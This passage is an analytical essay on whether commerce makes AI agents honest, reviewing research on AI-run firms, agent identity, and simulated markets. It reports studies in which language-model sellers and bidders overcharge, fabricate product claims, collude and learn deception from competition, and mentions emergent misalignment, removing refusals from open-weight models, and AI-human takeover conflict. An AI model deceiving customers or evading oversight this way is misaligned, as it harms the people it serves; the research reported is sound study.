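The evidence for any of this is thin. Only 65 senders played the main game, and the researchers urge caution. Attempts to influence behavior with a few words also have a poor record. In the most famous example, people who had read words about old age walked more slowly down a corridor, but the effect disappeared when Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012 and timed walkers with infrared sensors.

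### An hour and a lifetime

Field studies mostly find that people who are more exposed to markets treat strangers better. *Market interactions, trust and reciprocity* lists several such studies, though it describes the support in one of them as weak. The laboratory findings range from no effect to a substantial loss of concern for others. Both results could be correct, because the researchers were comparing different things.

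Falk and Szech compared people with similar pasts in different settings. Some participants chose alone and others in a market, but nearly all had grown up buying food and clothes in shops. The experiment could therefore show how an hour of bargaining affects such people, but not how twenty years of shopping had already affected them. Henrich's team instead gave the same game to people with very different pasts.

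Legal Planet raises a related objection to the claim that markets "erode" morals. "Erode" implies lasting damage, but a seller who let a mouse die for €5 may have treated his own pets as well as ever afterward. To show erosion, experimenters would have to test people again, alone, some time after they had traded. If each hour of trading did a little permanent damage, people who had bought and sold all their lives should treat strangers worst. The field studies find little sign of that, though few of them can rule out other differences between the people they compare.

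The victim is usually different too. In the dictator game the victim is the player's partner, while the mouse and the leprosy patient have no part in the deal. Commerce could teach people to be fair to anyone they deal with, including strangers, without teaching them to think about outsiders affected by the deal. The equal splits in Zurich are a small example.

That can't be the whole explanation, because some field studies do involve outsiders. People in Greenland's market economy reported their die rolls honestly even when a lie would have taken money only from an outsider. But they rolled alone and weren't bargaining with anyone. The Italians who posted lost letters weren't trading either. Someone may learn general honesty from living in a market society and still set part of it aside during a purchase, when a partner shares the responsibility and he is thinking about the price.

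Her town might even do more harm than a village of subsistence farmers who are less honest with strangers. The villagers buy few shirts, and most of the people their choices affect live nearby and can complain. Residents of a rich commercial town make thousands of purchases a day that affect people on other continents. They could become more honest with everyone they meet while doing more total harm to people they never meet.

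A decisive experiment would assign some people to years of trading and others to none, then test how both groups treat trading partners and bystanders, during a deal and outside one. Researchers can't do this with people, but they can give AI agents any trading history they choose.

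## Which mechanisms would work on an AI-run firm

Giving an AI agent a long trading history tests the doux commerce thesis only if that history could change something in the agent. Each of the five mechanisms in the eighteenth-century texts requires something different from a trader, and a human firm gets most of what they require by hiring people. A shop's new clerk, for example, brings his upbringing, his fear of losing the job and his wish to keep his neighbors' respect. An AI-run firm has only what the model learned in training, what its owner and the law impose on it, and whatever it writes down as it trades.

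| Mechanism | What people bring to a human firm | What an AI-run firm would have |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Foresight, a name they can't easily change, fear of disgrace and lawsuits | Foresight, if its goal covers future sales; a lasting name and liability only if someone imposes them |
| Selection | Fairly stable ways of dealing, which others copy imperfectly | Ways of dealing that an owner can copy exactly |
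| Interest over passion | Anger and pride for the pursuit of gain to restrain | Little to restrain, unless the agent imitates human passions |
| Norm learning | Habits that form with practice | Habits from training, and notes from its own trading |
| Sympathy through contact | Friends, neighbors and colleagues whose feelings matter to them | Plenty of conversation, but no ties outside the business |

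### Reputation without anyone to shame

An AI agent whose goal depends on future sales has the same reason as a selfish shopkeeper to be honest with regular customers, but how much it values those sales depends on its instructions. If the owner tells it to earn as much as it can by December 31, later sales don't count toward its goal, so it may cheat as that date approaches.

An AI-run firm avoids the risk that a clerk will pocket the change. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that developers could in principle design an agent's rewards so that it never shirks. They also warn that nobody can be sure what today's agents are optimizing, so an agent may fail its owner in ways that a lazy or greedy employee would not.

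The threat of disgrace is harder to replace. When a rumor ruined the Maghribi trader Abun ben Sadaqa's business, he could not start again as someone else. An owner can delete a disgraced AI agent and start a copy under another name the same day. If customers know who the owner is, they can sue him or avoid his other shops, which gives him a reason to choose an honest agent. Otherwise, they can only avoid the agent's old name.

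Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent in that position. Their main point is that a good reputation also increases what an agent can steal. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 of its customers' money each month for a 5 percent fee, and could steal half. It would earn 50 this month by staying honest and 500 by stealing. When its business was a tenth of the size, it could have stolen only 50. If starting again under a new name costs 100, that cost alone deters the small theft but not the large one. The agent would also lose more future fees by abandoning the larger business, so its choice depends on how quickly it can rebuild.

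One remedy is a stake, a deposit that the agent loses if it cheats. In this example, a stake of 450 would remove the immediate advantage of theft, because the agent would keep only 50, the same as its honest fee. A smaller stake might be enough if the agent also has future business to protect. Honest agents have to tie up money too, though, and Gatta and colleagues note that this can affect how hard the agents work.

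An agent that cheats may also do better by keeping its old name. Suppose its rating is 0.95 out of 1, and each month's reviews make up 5 percent of the score. If it steals from everyone for a month and scores zero, its rating falls only to about 0.90, and it keeps its long record. A system that averages theft with late deliveries therefore punishes theft lightly. Customers need to see the theft separately, or the marketplace needs to expel the agent.

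### Names and records for software

People's legal identities had to be created too. Hadfield and Koh write that the Qin state in China imposed surnames in the fourth century BCE so that it could tax and conscript people, and that Athenians had to register as citizens before they could own land or enforce a contract in court. They wrote in 2025 that AI agents still lacked the infrastructure for legal identity, and described two ways to build it.

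One way to assign liability is to register each agent to a person or company that is responsible for everything it does. But courts seldom hold people responsible for actions they could not foresee or control, and a principal usually answers only for what an agent had real or apparent authority to do. If an owner tells his agent to make a million dollars, it is hard to say which methods he authorized. Another way is to treat the agent like a corporation, which can sue and be sued in its own name. The agent would then need assets that a court could seize. An agent with $500 of its own and $5,000 of its customers' money would still have little to lose.

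Recent proposals differ on whether an AI agent should be tied to a legal person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would require every agent that engages in consequential activity to have a registration linked to an identified legal person, preferably from its creation, because an agent that registers late has no record of who authorized its earlier acts. *The Agent Economy* (2026) instead envisages agents that have their own digital wallets and identities, independent of any human operator, and earn trust through a public record of past performance. Such a record would be enough for reputation to work only if an agent could not easily replace a bad record with a new one.

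*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) would tie the identity to the software itself. The register would hold a hash, a short code computed from the model's architecture and weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training). Any change to the weights would change the hash, so the agent would have to pass its audit again. This would prevent an owner from certifying an honest model and then retraining it to cheat. But an owner could still rewrite the agent's instructions without changing the hash.

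Some of the infrastructure now exists. ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, gives each agent a lasting identifier and a public place for customers' feedback. Gatta and colleagues point out that it identifies the agent but not whoever controls it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, discusses verifiable credentials, claims about an agent that others can check. They argue that such safeguards must be in place before trading begins, because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, often too quickly for people to supervise in real time.

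A complete and permanent record may not be best. Hadfield and Koh ask whether a market should blacklist an agent forever for accidentally breaking one contract, and cite research in which erasing some records improves results. They also discuss agents that can erase or falsify records themselves. In a 2025 model by Harry Pei, this ability always destroys cooperation among long-lived traders, though it can sometimes survive when traders stay in the market for a moderate time.

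Reputation could work better among agents than among people because buyers would be better informed. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to make it much cheaper to verify identities and enforce contracts. A tourist rarely reads every review of a shop before buying a bottle of water, but her agent could do so in a second, and could report just as quickly that the shop gave her the wrong change. In the honesty condition, this would raise the chance that customers discover cheating. Dishonest sellers would respond by writing reviews to mislead her agent. Shahidi and colleagues expect more attempts to exploit agents' decision rules as agents become more important.

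### Selection by customers and by owners

Selection should work much faster on AI agents than on people. An owner can copy a successful agent exactly and install it in a hundred shops within a day, whereas a young merchant who admires an honest dealer may learn only some of his habits. This faster selection could make agents more honest or less, depending on which the market rewards.

Customers reward honesty where they can detect it, but they choose only the shop. The owner chooses the agent that runs it, and one that shortchanges tourists without losing any regulars earns him more than an honest one. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, an experiment with markets for expert services, Erlei (2025) found that AI experts earned substantially more than human experts, at their customers' expense. That difference would give an owner who knew of it a reason to replace human staff with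 AI.

Hadfield and Koh describe an extreme version, from a 2023 model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes. In the model, machines can make goods for people or copies of themselves, and some "mutant" machines multiply faster than the others. If buyers can't tell mutants from machines that work properly, the mutants take over until the whole economy is machines making machines and people consume nothing. Real buyers would presumably notice before then, but the model shows that competition can favor whatever copies itself fastest when buyers can't see the difference.

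### Little anger to restrain

Ricard thought commerce made proud merchants supple. An agent with no pride is already supple, so commerce can't improve it in this way. Such an agent is unlikely to insult a rude customer or ruin itself in a feud with a competitor. These would be real advantages over human shopkeepers, but they would not be effects of commerce.

However, agents can behave as if they had passions. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes presented itself as a character called Sydney, which was volatile, defensive and at times hostile. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) reports that models from other companies fall into similar behavior after only a few lines of prompting. Companies now usually modify their models to prevent this. If some of the behavior survives, a profit goal might restrain it, much as the eighteenth-century writers expected the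 desire for gain to restrain anger.

An owner might also want his agent to seem proud. People often get better terms when they send someone less desperate for a deal to bargain for them, and Hadfield and Koh note that owners can choose an AI agent's preferences more freely than a human agent's. A wholesaler could set his agent to reject any offer below 80. If the shop's agent will never pay more than 60, the two won't trade, even if the goods cost the wholesaler 40 and are worth 100 to the shop. Each owner would have had a commercial incentive to make his agent stubborn, but both would lose a profitable deal.

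Lacking the passions could also make an agent behave worse. A shopkeeper who would be ashamed to cheat a tourist has a motive for honesty that does not come from calculation. An agent without anger or shame would treat the tourist according to its goal and any rules it has learned.

### Habits and notes

A shopkeeper who gives correct change for twenty years may come to do it without thinking. The same experience usually doesn't change a deployed AI model's weights. The agent can write itself a note to count change carefully and read it before the next sale, which may produce the same behavior. But the owner can delete the note, and a new copy without it starts with no experience of the shop.

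A developer could come closer to forming a habit in the model by training its next version on records of past sales. What the model learned would depend on what the training rewarded. Suppose cheating a customer earns the shop an extra 5, but one cheated customer in fifty finds out and costs it 100. The shop then gains an average of 3 per cheated customer, so training that rewards profit would make the agent more likely to cheat. A human shopkeeper would learn from the same results, but he might also feel bad about cheating the 49 customers who never found out.

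Training can affect far more than the behavior it targets. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to write computer code with hidden security flaws. When a user described trouble with a spouse, the retrained model suggested hiring an assassin, which the original model did not do. If the effects of training in one kind of dishonesty can spread, the effects of practice at honest trade might spread too, though the experiment did not test this. The result is worrying for a firm whose agents learn from profitable deceptions, because they might also start to behave badly outside trade.

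### Nobody to refuse

If a shop owner tells his assistant to short-change tourists, she may refuse, resign or tell her family and neighbours. He can look for someone more willing, but each person he asks is another possible witness. Large frauds usually need a team, as Granovetter pointed out, and honest people are hard to recruit into one.

An AI agent has no family or neighbors to influence its conduct. If it will falsify one invoice, a thousand copies of it will probably do the same, and the owner does not have to win the loyalty of each. But if developers have trained the model to refuse, the owner can't find a more compliant copy, as he might find a more compliant clerk among ten. He would have to switch models or modify this one. Hadfield and Koh note that anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, so a determined owner may be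 able to remove the refusal.

The salesmen and purchasing agents in Macaulay's study took years to become friends. AI agents could exchange far more messages in a week, and an agent with a good memory might recall every favor, so they would not lack contact. But Hume thought considerate conversation came from a wish to please, and an AI agent can produce it without that wish. Its friendly messages are therefore weak evidence that it would protect a customer at the shop's expense.

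### What a model learns before it trades

A defender of AI-run firms can reply that character matters more than where it came from. Henrich's evidence suggests that people, too, learn fairness to strangers more from their community than from their own trading. Language models have learned from vast amounts of human writing, including contracts, complaints, sermons and advice about money. If that writing contains the norms of market societies, an agent could start out with habits that took those societies centuries to develop, and it would matter little that its own sales added nothing to them.

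There is some evidence for this. Erlei cites a 2023 experiment by Bauer and colleagues in which a GPT model played a single prisoner's dilemma with an anonymous person. It cooperated at high rates, although cheating would have earned it more and the two would not meet again. But the writing that teaches models fairness also includes economics textbooks, in which traders maximize profit. Hadfield and Koh cite work that questions whether language models have stable preferences, so the same agent might follow a fairness norm in one conversation and maximize profit in the next. Human firms have a similar problem with employees whose conduct changes with the setting.

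### Goals that customers can read

An agent's goal can also be easier to inspect than a person's motives. Hume's knave avoids detection because nobody can read his mind. When an AI agent runs a shop, someone has written down what it should try to achieve, and customers could ask to see it.

Erlei's experiment shows how much this could matter. His experts sold services like car repairs, whose quality the customer can't easily judge. Each customer was equally likely to have a big problem or a small one. A cheap repair cost the expert 2 and fixed only small problems, while a thorough repair cost 6 and fixed both. A fixed problem was worth 10 to the customer. Each market lasted one round, so experts had no reputation to protect.

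A customer who expects a selfish expert assumes that she will get the cheap repair. A working repair is worth 10 to her, and the cheap one works half the time, so it is worth 5 on average. She can earn 1.6 by staying out of the market, and prices are whole numbers, so she will pay at most 3. If she knows that the expert's AI agent has instructions to maximize the sum of her earnings and the expert's, she can expect a repair that works, and in theory competition brings the price to 5. Total earnings in a market of four experts and four customers would double, from 12 to 24.

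When human experts could delegate their decisions to an AI agent, most did, and more did when they could also choose its goal. The two most popular goals were to maximize combined earnings and to maximize the expert's own. If customers could see the chosen goal, experts who had chosen combined earnings strongly outcompeted both those with selfish agents and those who made their own decisions. These markets were more efficient than markets with only human experts, but the improvement disappeared when customers could not see the goals. In a separate simulation without people, no customer agent approached an expert unless the rules made experts liable for fixing the problem. Without that rule, customer agents stayed away even when the expert's agent had generous instructions, because they could not see those instructions.

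Selection can therefore favor decent goals if customers can read them, but it may not favor equality. According to Erlei's theory, an expert whose agent tries to equalize earnings leaves the customer with 3 on average, while one whose agent maximizes combined earnings leaves her with 5. Customers would go to the second expert. He could still charge for work he hadn't done, because overcharging moves money from the customer to the expert and leaves their combined earnings unchanged.

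Customers in this experiment could rely on the researcher to show them the real goal. A real shop could display one set of instructions and run another, and Erlei suggests that disclosure may need regulation to be credible. Even the owner may not know all of his agent's goals. Stocker and Lehr's *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) describes "shadow principals," such as developers or advertisers, who can shape an agent's goal without the user noticing. Erlei tested a Claude model from October 2024, and newer models may follow written goals more or less faithfully.

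AI agents may be able to inspect each other more thoroughly than human traders can. Hadfield and Koh discuss programs that read each other's code before they act. Suppose each of two owners submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical and cheats otherwise. The programs cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, and neither owner gains by submitting a different one. No human trader can offer such a guarantee, and it would be much harder to offer with language models than with simple programs, because nobody can yet reliably read an intention from hundreds of billions of weights.

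### Trade as a reason for peace

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about what AI systems will value. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he attributes part of the worry to an old fear of strangers. Our ancestors could keep the peace only with people they knew, but later societies developed trade, contracts, laws and treaties, which work between people who look, talk and act differently. AI systems would need to be similar enough to us to use these methods, but would not have to share our other aims. Hanson compares this to choosing a country to retire to, where a sensible person would care more about whether the people respect property than about how they answer a survey on values. He hopes that if AI systems rely on the same law as humans to keep peace among themselves, they will have a reason to maintain that law.

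*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts Hanson's point about people who each want good things for themselves, but argues that an AI system could instead want good things for us. It compares the benefits of trading with the world economy to those of living in one that wanted above all to please you. Even if such an AI is possible, this does not refute Hanson, because law is most useful when attempts to give AI systems the right values have failed.

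The legal scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a more specific proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They expect AI systems with human-level abilities to have goals that people do not want. In their view, each side's best strategy would then be to disempower or destroy the other permanently, even though the conflict would be very damaging. They propose allowing AI systems to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as corporations can. An AI system could then sell its work an hour at a time and keep the payment, and a long series of these small deals would give both sides something to lose by fighting. Salib and Goldstein justify these rights on the grounds of human safety rather than AI welfare.

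This is close to Montesquieu's argument about trade between nations. It also assumes that people will still have something worth selling to AI systems. Under the honesty condition, an AI system keeps the peace if future trade with people is worth more to it than what it could seize. If it learns to do everything that people now do for it, future trade is worth little, and Jha's condition for peace, that the stronger side can't easily copy what the weaker one supplies, would no longer hold. *AI Rights for Human Safety* itself calls basic rights "not a panacea" and considers adding legal duties for AI systems.

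### Institutions that needed people

Kulveit and colleagues apply a similar worry to the whole economy, without assuming that any AI system attacks anyone. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to run. Wages have made up about 60 percent of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP. People can therefore influence firms by striking, boycotting them or refusing to work for them. A company with a bad reputation may have to pay more to recruit engineers, but it could instead use competent AI workers that would do the job regardless of what it makes.

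On this view, an AI-run firm might be completely honest with its customers and still leave people worse off. If it employs nobody and sells mostly to other AI-run firms, it can pay its bills on time while bidding up the price of land and energy that people need. Firms that kept people in charge might lose business to it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could live well for a time on investments or government payments, but expect them to gradually lose influence over what the economy produces.

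Being needed has not always protected people, however. The mine owners of Spanish America needed miners and worked them without mercy. Institutions have had to treat people well mainly when people could refuse to cooperate, and their ability to refuse has often depended on law. Hanson's answer could still be right, because people who can't strike might still own property and vote. But the law would have to protect them against firms that no longer needed their work, and Kulveit and colleagues expect such firms to use their wealth to influence the law.

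The change may begin before AI agents run firms alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If the people on those teams defer to the assistants' judgment, their work may no longer reflect their own values, but the teams could still win because they are faster. A shop's human manager could then still sign every order but no longer provide much of a check.

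### Predictions

An experimenter can start two identical copies of an agent and let only one trade. If commerce improves character through norm learning, the trading copy should then be more honest than the other in an unreported sale to a one-time customer. A third copy should do an equal amount of work that involves no trade, in case any long experience has the same effect. If the trading copy returns to its original behavior after the experimenter erases its notes, the improvement was stored in those notes.

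If agents are instead honest to protect their reputations, they should behave honestly while customers share what they know, and cheat more if they learn that the market closes tomorrow or that they can easily start trading under a new name. An agent that is equally honest in all these conditions is probably following a rule from its training.

An experimenter could test selection by running a hundred shops and repeatedly replacing the ten least profitable agents with copies of the ten most profitable. Honesty should spread when buyers discover most defects and decline when they discover few. In another version, buyers could see either each agent's real instructions or a version the owner could misstate. Erlei's results suggest that honest agents would gain customers if buyers saw the real instructions, but would lose that advantage if owners could misstate them.

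The interest-over-passion mechanism can work only on an agent that sometimes behaves angrily. If it works, an agent with a profit goal should retaliate less against insulting customers than a copy without one. To test sympathy, an experimenter could have half of the agents talk with a tourist before the sale and give the rest only an order form. If contact creates sympathy, the agents that talked with her should treat her better, even though she can't report the shop. The experiment should also include someone who is harmed by the sale but never speaks to the agent, because sympathy through contact wouldn't protect that person.

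## Controlled experiments with AI agents in simulated markets

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, ran the closest test so far of whether reputation keeps AI traders honest. They put copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 into small markets for what economists call credence goods, services such as car repairs where a customer may never learn whether she needed what she paid for. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, had run almost the same experiment with people, so the AI traders' behavior can be compared with that of human traders.

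### Three ways to cheat a customer

Each market has four sellers and four customers. The payoffs and the even chance of a big or small problem are the same as in Erlei's earlier experiment. A cheap repair costs the seller 2 and fixes only small problems, a thorough one costs 6 and fixes both, and a fixed problem is worth 10 to the customer. Sellers post a price for each repair, and a customer who picks a seller has to accept the seller's diagnosis and pay the bill.

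Suppose a seller charges 3 for the cheap repair and 7 for the thorough one, and earns 1 on each if he is honest. He can undertreat a customer by giving her the cheap repair for a big problem. If he also bills her for the thorough one, he earns 5 and she loses 7. He can overcharge a customer with a small problem by doing the cheap repair and billing her for the thorough one, which gains him an extra 4 at her expense. He can also overtreat her by doing a thorough repair she doesn't need, though he gains nothing from it at these prices. Customers can detect only undertreatment, because the thorough repair always works and a problem that remains therefore shows that the seller cheated.

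Erlei and Meub gave the sellers one of four goals and ran 15 markets of 16 rounds in each version. In the versions with reputation, customers could recognize each seller from round to round and had a record of what they had earned. In the others, the sellers' labels changed every round. The table shows how often sellers cheated in completed sales, first without reputation and then with it.

| Sellers | Undertreatment | Overcharging |
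|---|---|---|
| People (Dulleck and colleagues) | 73% → 64% | 79% → 62% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 100% → 87% | 62% → 100% |
| GPT-5.1, maximize own earnings | 100% → 100% | 99% → 95% |
| GPT-5.1, care only about fairness | 2% → 5% | 4% → 21% |
| GPT-5.1, maximize combined earnings | 6% → 3% | 7% → 7% |

The seller's goal mattered far more than reputation. AI sellers given no goal cheated about as much as those told to be selfish, while those told to care about the customer seldom cheated. Human sellers also cheated often, but at rates between these extremes.

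The jump in overcharging by sellers with no stated goal, from 62 to 100 percent, covers only completed sales. Only about one seller in four had any customers in a typical round, so this rate depends on which few sellers the customers chose. When Erlei and Meub counted what every seller planned for every customer, reputation made these sellers about two percentage points less likely to overcharge.

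In single-round markets where customers couldn't check which repair they had received, nearly all of them stayed away unless sellers aimed to maximize combined earnings or the rules made sellers liable for fixing the problem. Over 16 rounds, sellers cut their prices and most customers began to buy, and they kept buying from sellers who had cheated them. Erlei and Meub conclude that customers looked mainly at price and gave little weight to sellers' incentives.

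Erlei and Meub also report that reputation hurt the customers of selfish sellers, but the difference may be due to luck. These customers together earned $55 over 16 rounds with reputation and $160 without it, and they would have earned $102 by staying out of the market. The sellers' conduct can't explain the gap, because in both versions they undertreated every customer with a big problem and charged about 4 per repair. The published prices and earnings imply that about 69 percent of customers had small problems in the version without reputation, compared with 48 percent in the version with it.

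### A record that only one customer sees

This experiment is a weak test of reputation in general. Each customer knew only how a seller had treated her and couldn't warn the other three, so the result does not show that a public record would fail. The players also knew that the market would close after round 16, so by backward induction a selfish seller should cheat from the start. Standard theory therefore predicts that reputation will make no difference among selfish traders, and it made almost none for the sellers with selfish instructions.

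The human sellers faced the same known end point, and reputation still reduced their cheating somewhat, but it did little for the market as a whole. The share of possible gains from trade that people achieved rose only from 13 to 14 percent. Dulleck and colleagues, whose experiment had 936 participants, conclude that reputation "has little influence, as predicted."

Prices were also too low for honest sellers to make a profit. In markets with reputation, successful sellers with no stated goal charged about 4.7 for a thorough repair, which costs 6 to perform. At those prices, a seller who always did the right repair and charged the posted price would have lost about half a unit per customer. Klein and Leffler argued that buyers should pay a premium to keep sellers honest and treat a very low price as a warning, but the GPT-5.1 customers treated it as a bargain.

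The well-behaved sellers had the same problem. Those who maximized combined earnings lost around 1 per round on average, so they would go bankrupt in a real market. When customers could see which repair they had received, fair-minded sellers earned slightly more than selfish ones. But all the sellers in a market had the same goal, so the experiment cannot show which kind would win customers from the other.

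The instructions may also have encouraged cheating. Each agent was told to pretend to be a participant and stay in character, and sellers in markets without liability were told that the law did not require them to fix the customer's problem. GPT-5.1 may therefore have been playing the selfish trader of an economics textbook. An agent in a real shop would have different instructions, though an owner could easily write ones with the same effect.

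### Ratings that everyone can see

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether public ratings keep sellers honest. The sellers and buyers were copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Each seller chose the real quality of its goods and the quality it advertised. Buyers discovered the real quality after paying and left a thumbs-up or thumbs-down that everyone could see after a delay. When ratings were the only check, sellers still misrepresented their goods.

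Deception fell when sellers' advertisements were backed by a warrant, a deposit that the seller forfeits to the buyer if she proves the advertisement false. Suppose good quality costs 4 more to produce than bad quality. A seller gains 4 from each false advertisement that succeeds, but with a deposit of 6 he ends up 2 worse off than an honest seller whenever a buyer challenges him. The deposit works even on the last day of trading, when a rating has lost its value. According to Lei and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Mehta and co-authors had the same two results with human buyers and AI sellers, so ratings did not fail only because AI buyers didn't use them.

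*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that separates conduct from character more cleanly. AI merchants wrote product listings in competition with one another. Each merchant saw some of its product's real features and could add others. Even when told to be honest, merchants under competitive pressure had fabrication rates of 63 to 80 percent, depending on the model.

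The marketplace in this experiment can't check merchants' claims, so it lowers a merchant's star rating when too many buyers complain, and a lower rating reduces sales. Satisfied buyers sometimes complain by mistake, so the marketplace penalizes only complaints above a rate of about 7.5 percent, which spares honest merchants. The penalty is up to 4.6 times as severe for a merchant with a perfect rating as for one with the lowest, because buyers are assumed to scrutinize a trusted seller less and so complain less often when he lies.

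A lower rating changed a merchant's behavior only when the experimenters followed it with a short note in the merchant's instructions. The note reminded the merchant to watch its rating and sales and to reconsider anything that might have hurt them. Merchants that received the note fabricated much less, and a placebo note with the same timing did not account for the drop. Merchants whose ratings stayed high whatever they wrote never received the note and kept lying.

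These merchants behaved like Hume's knave, who is honest only when dishonesty would hurt his own interests. They also lacked some of the foresight that the reputation mechanism requires, since they connected their lies with lost sales only when reminded. An owner who noticed the losses would have a commercial reason to remind them.

### Training a seller on what sells

The GPT-5.1 sellers could read a history of earlier rounds, but trading did not change the model itself. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead trained models on what simulated customers preferred. They used two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, with about 8 billion parameters each. Each model wrote two sales pitches for the same electronics product from Amazon. Another language model then played twenty customers with different personalities, who each chose the pitch they preferred.

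El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate only the pitch that most customers preferred. In text feedback, it also learns to predict what the customers thought of both pitches. El and Zou then had each model write pitches for 1,024 new products and asked GPT-4o to flag any that misrepresented the product. In one example, a trained model said a watch case was silicone, which the product description did not support. An untrained model did not mention the material.

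| Model and training | Preferred over the untrained model's pitch | Pitches with misrepresentation, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |

The paper's abstract reports that a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but those numbers come from different rows of the table. The 6.3 is Llama's gain from rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7 percent. The 14 percent rise came with text feedback, where the gain was 5.9. Both gains measure how far customers' preference for the trained model's pitch exceeded an even split, not an increase in sales.

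The absolute changes are small. With text feedback, Llama went from misrepresenting about 23 products in 1,024 to about 27. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times and flagged the same share before and after training in two of those checks, so the whole increase comes from the third. Qwen's increase under rejection fine-tuning, from about 9 products to about 15, appeared more consistently. But customers hardly preferred its new pitches, so it became less accurate but barely more persuasive.

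El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described by age, income and education instead of by personal biographies. This time Llama's misrepresentation rate under text feedback rose from 2.44 to 3.58 percent, and the rate was higher in every check after training than in any check before it. This is the best evidence in the sales experiment that a model can learn to mislead from market success. But Qwen's results suggest that a seller can become much more persuasive while lying hardly any more. Customers preferred its new pitches nearly 58 percent of the time, one of the largest gains in the experiment, while its misrepresentation rate rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

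The training also gave the models no reason to avoid lying. A simulated customer never received the product, so she could not discover that the case wasn't silicone or choose another seller next time. In terms of the honesty condition, the chance of discovery was zero. El and Zou acknowledge that real customers might penalize made-up claims, which would reduce the problem.

### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

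An agent can also learn from competition by changing its written instructions. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evolving Deception* with six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two agents bid for a contract, and each knew its own real abilities, costs and delivery times. A client, played by GPT-4o, chose between them based only on their claims. Another copy of GPT-4o compared the claims with the truth. The agent then reflected on what had happened and revised its strategy.

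Agents given no instructions about deception won 2 to 10 percent of contracts before revising their strategies and 20 to 48 percent afterward. The share of their statements containing a deception also rose for every model, for example from 64 to 78 percent for GPT-5. Judging by their notes, much of the deception appears to have been deliberate. In a version of the experiment that asked agents to reflect freely, Gemini explicitly chose to deceive in 80 percent of its turns.

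Although the paper's title refers to evolution, each agent revised its strategy only once. Between 84 and 94 percent of the agents' first bids, made before that revision, already contained at least one falsehood, so competition increased their deception rather than introducing it. Lies may not account for all the new contracts, because an agent that has seen a rival's bid can also improve its own in honest ways.

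Ying and colleagues tested this by telling some agents to develop honest strategies. Gemini then won every contract, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that deception wins. But these supposedly honest agents still made deceptive statements in about 40 percent of their turns, and Gemini's bids contained more false claims in total than when it had reflected freely. The experiment therefore didn't test an honest bidder. The deceptive strategies also transferred better to unfamiliar contracts, though the researchers tried only nine.

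The client in this simulation never saw the finished work, so a contractor could win by promising delivery in six weeks even if he needed twelve. Normally, he would face an angry customer in week seven. Like Smith's ambassadors, the simulated contractor had little future business to lose.

### Fair splits and warm words

Agents do not cheat in every experiment. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) asked people to write instructions for agents that negotiated for them as buyers and sellers. Erlei and Meub report that these agents reproduced human norms and often settled on fair splits. A model trained on human writing may therefore follow some rules of fair dealing from its first negotiation.

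However, the agents' outcomes varied at least as much as those of people negotiating directly, and who had written an agent's instructions often mattered more than the information it had. The authors call the ability to make an agent follow one's aims "machine fluency" in their abstract, which is quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025). Much of an agent's conduct can therefore come from its owner. A fair-minded shopkeeper who writes poor instructions might end up with a harsher agent than he wanted.

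In early 2025, researchers held an international competition in which people designed negotiating agents, inspired by Robert Axelrod's 1980s computer tournaments on cooperation. According to MIT Sloan, "agents that were cold or ruthless tended to perform worse," though many entrants had expected a ruthless agent to do best. This fits the eighteenth-century claim that commerce rewards agreeable manners, which apparently holds even when both traders are machines. But a warm agent can still be dishonest, for example by falsely claiming that a watch case is made of silicone.

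Other simulations suggest that repeated dealings can make agents more cooperative. El and Zou cite several works, including Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in which repeated interaction between models produced cooperation and social norms. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng et al., 2025) describes a simulation by Dai and co-authors in which agents began by fighting over resources and gradually formed a social contract. Those agents had something to gain from each other's restraint, but a seller has no such gain when his customer can't tell that he cheated her.

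Cooperation between traders also doesn't always benefit others. Lei and colleagues cite work in which AI agents colluded in auctions, and Erlei and Meub cite similar tendencies among competing sellers. A test of cooperation would give high scores to collusion like that of Smith's tradesmen, who met for amusement and ended up raising prices.

### When the customers are models too

Most of these experiments use AI customers because they are cheap and can trade thousands of times. They can be a good substitute for people when the experiment measures first impressions of a sales pitch. El and Zou showed human participants pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training with text feedback and one written after. The participants preferred the later description in 56.2 percent of cases, and simulated customers preferred it in 55.9 percent.

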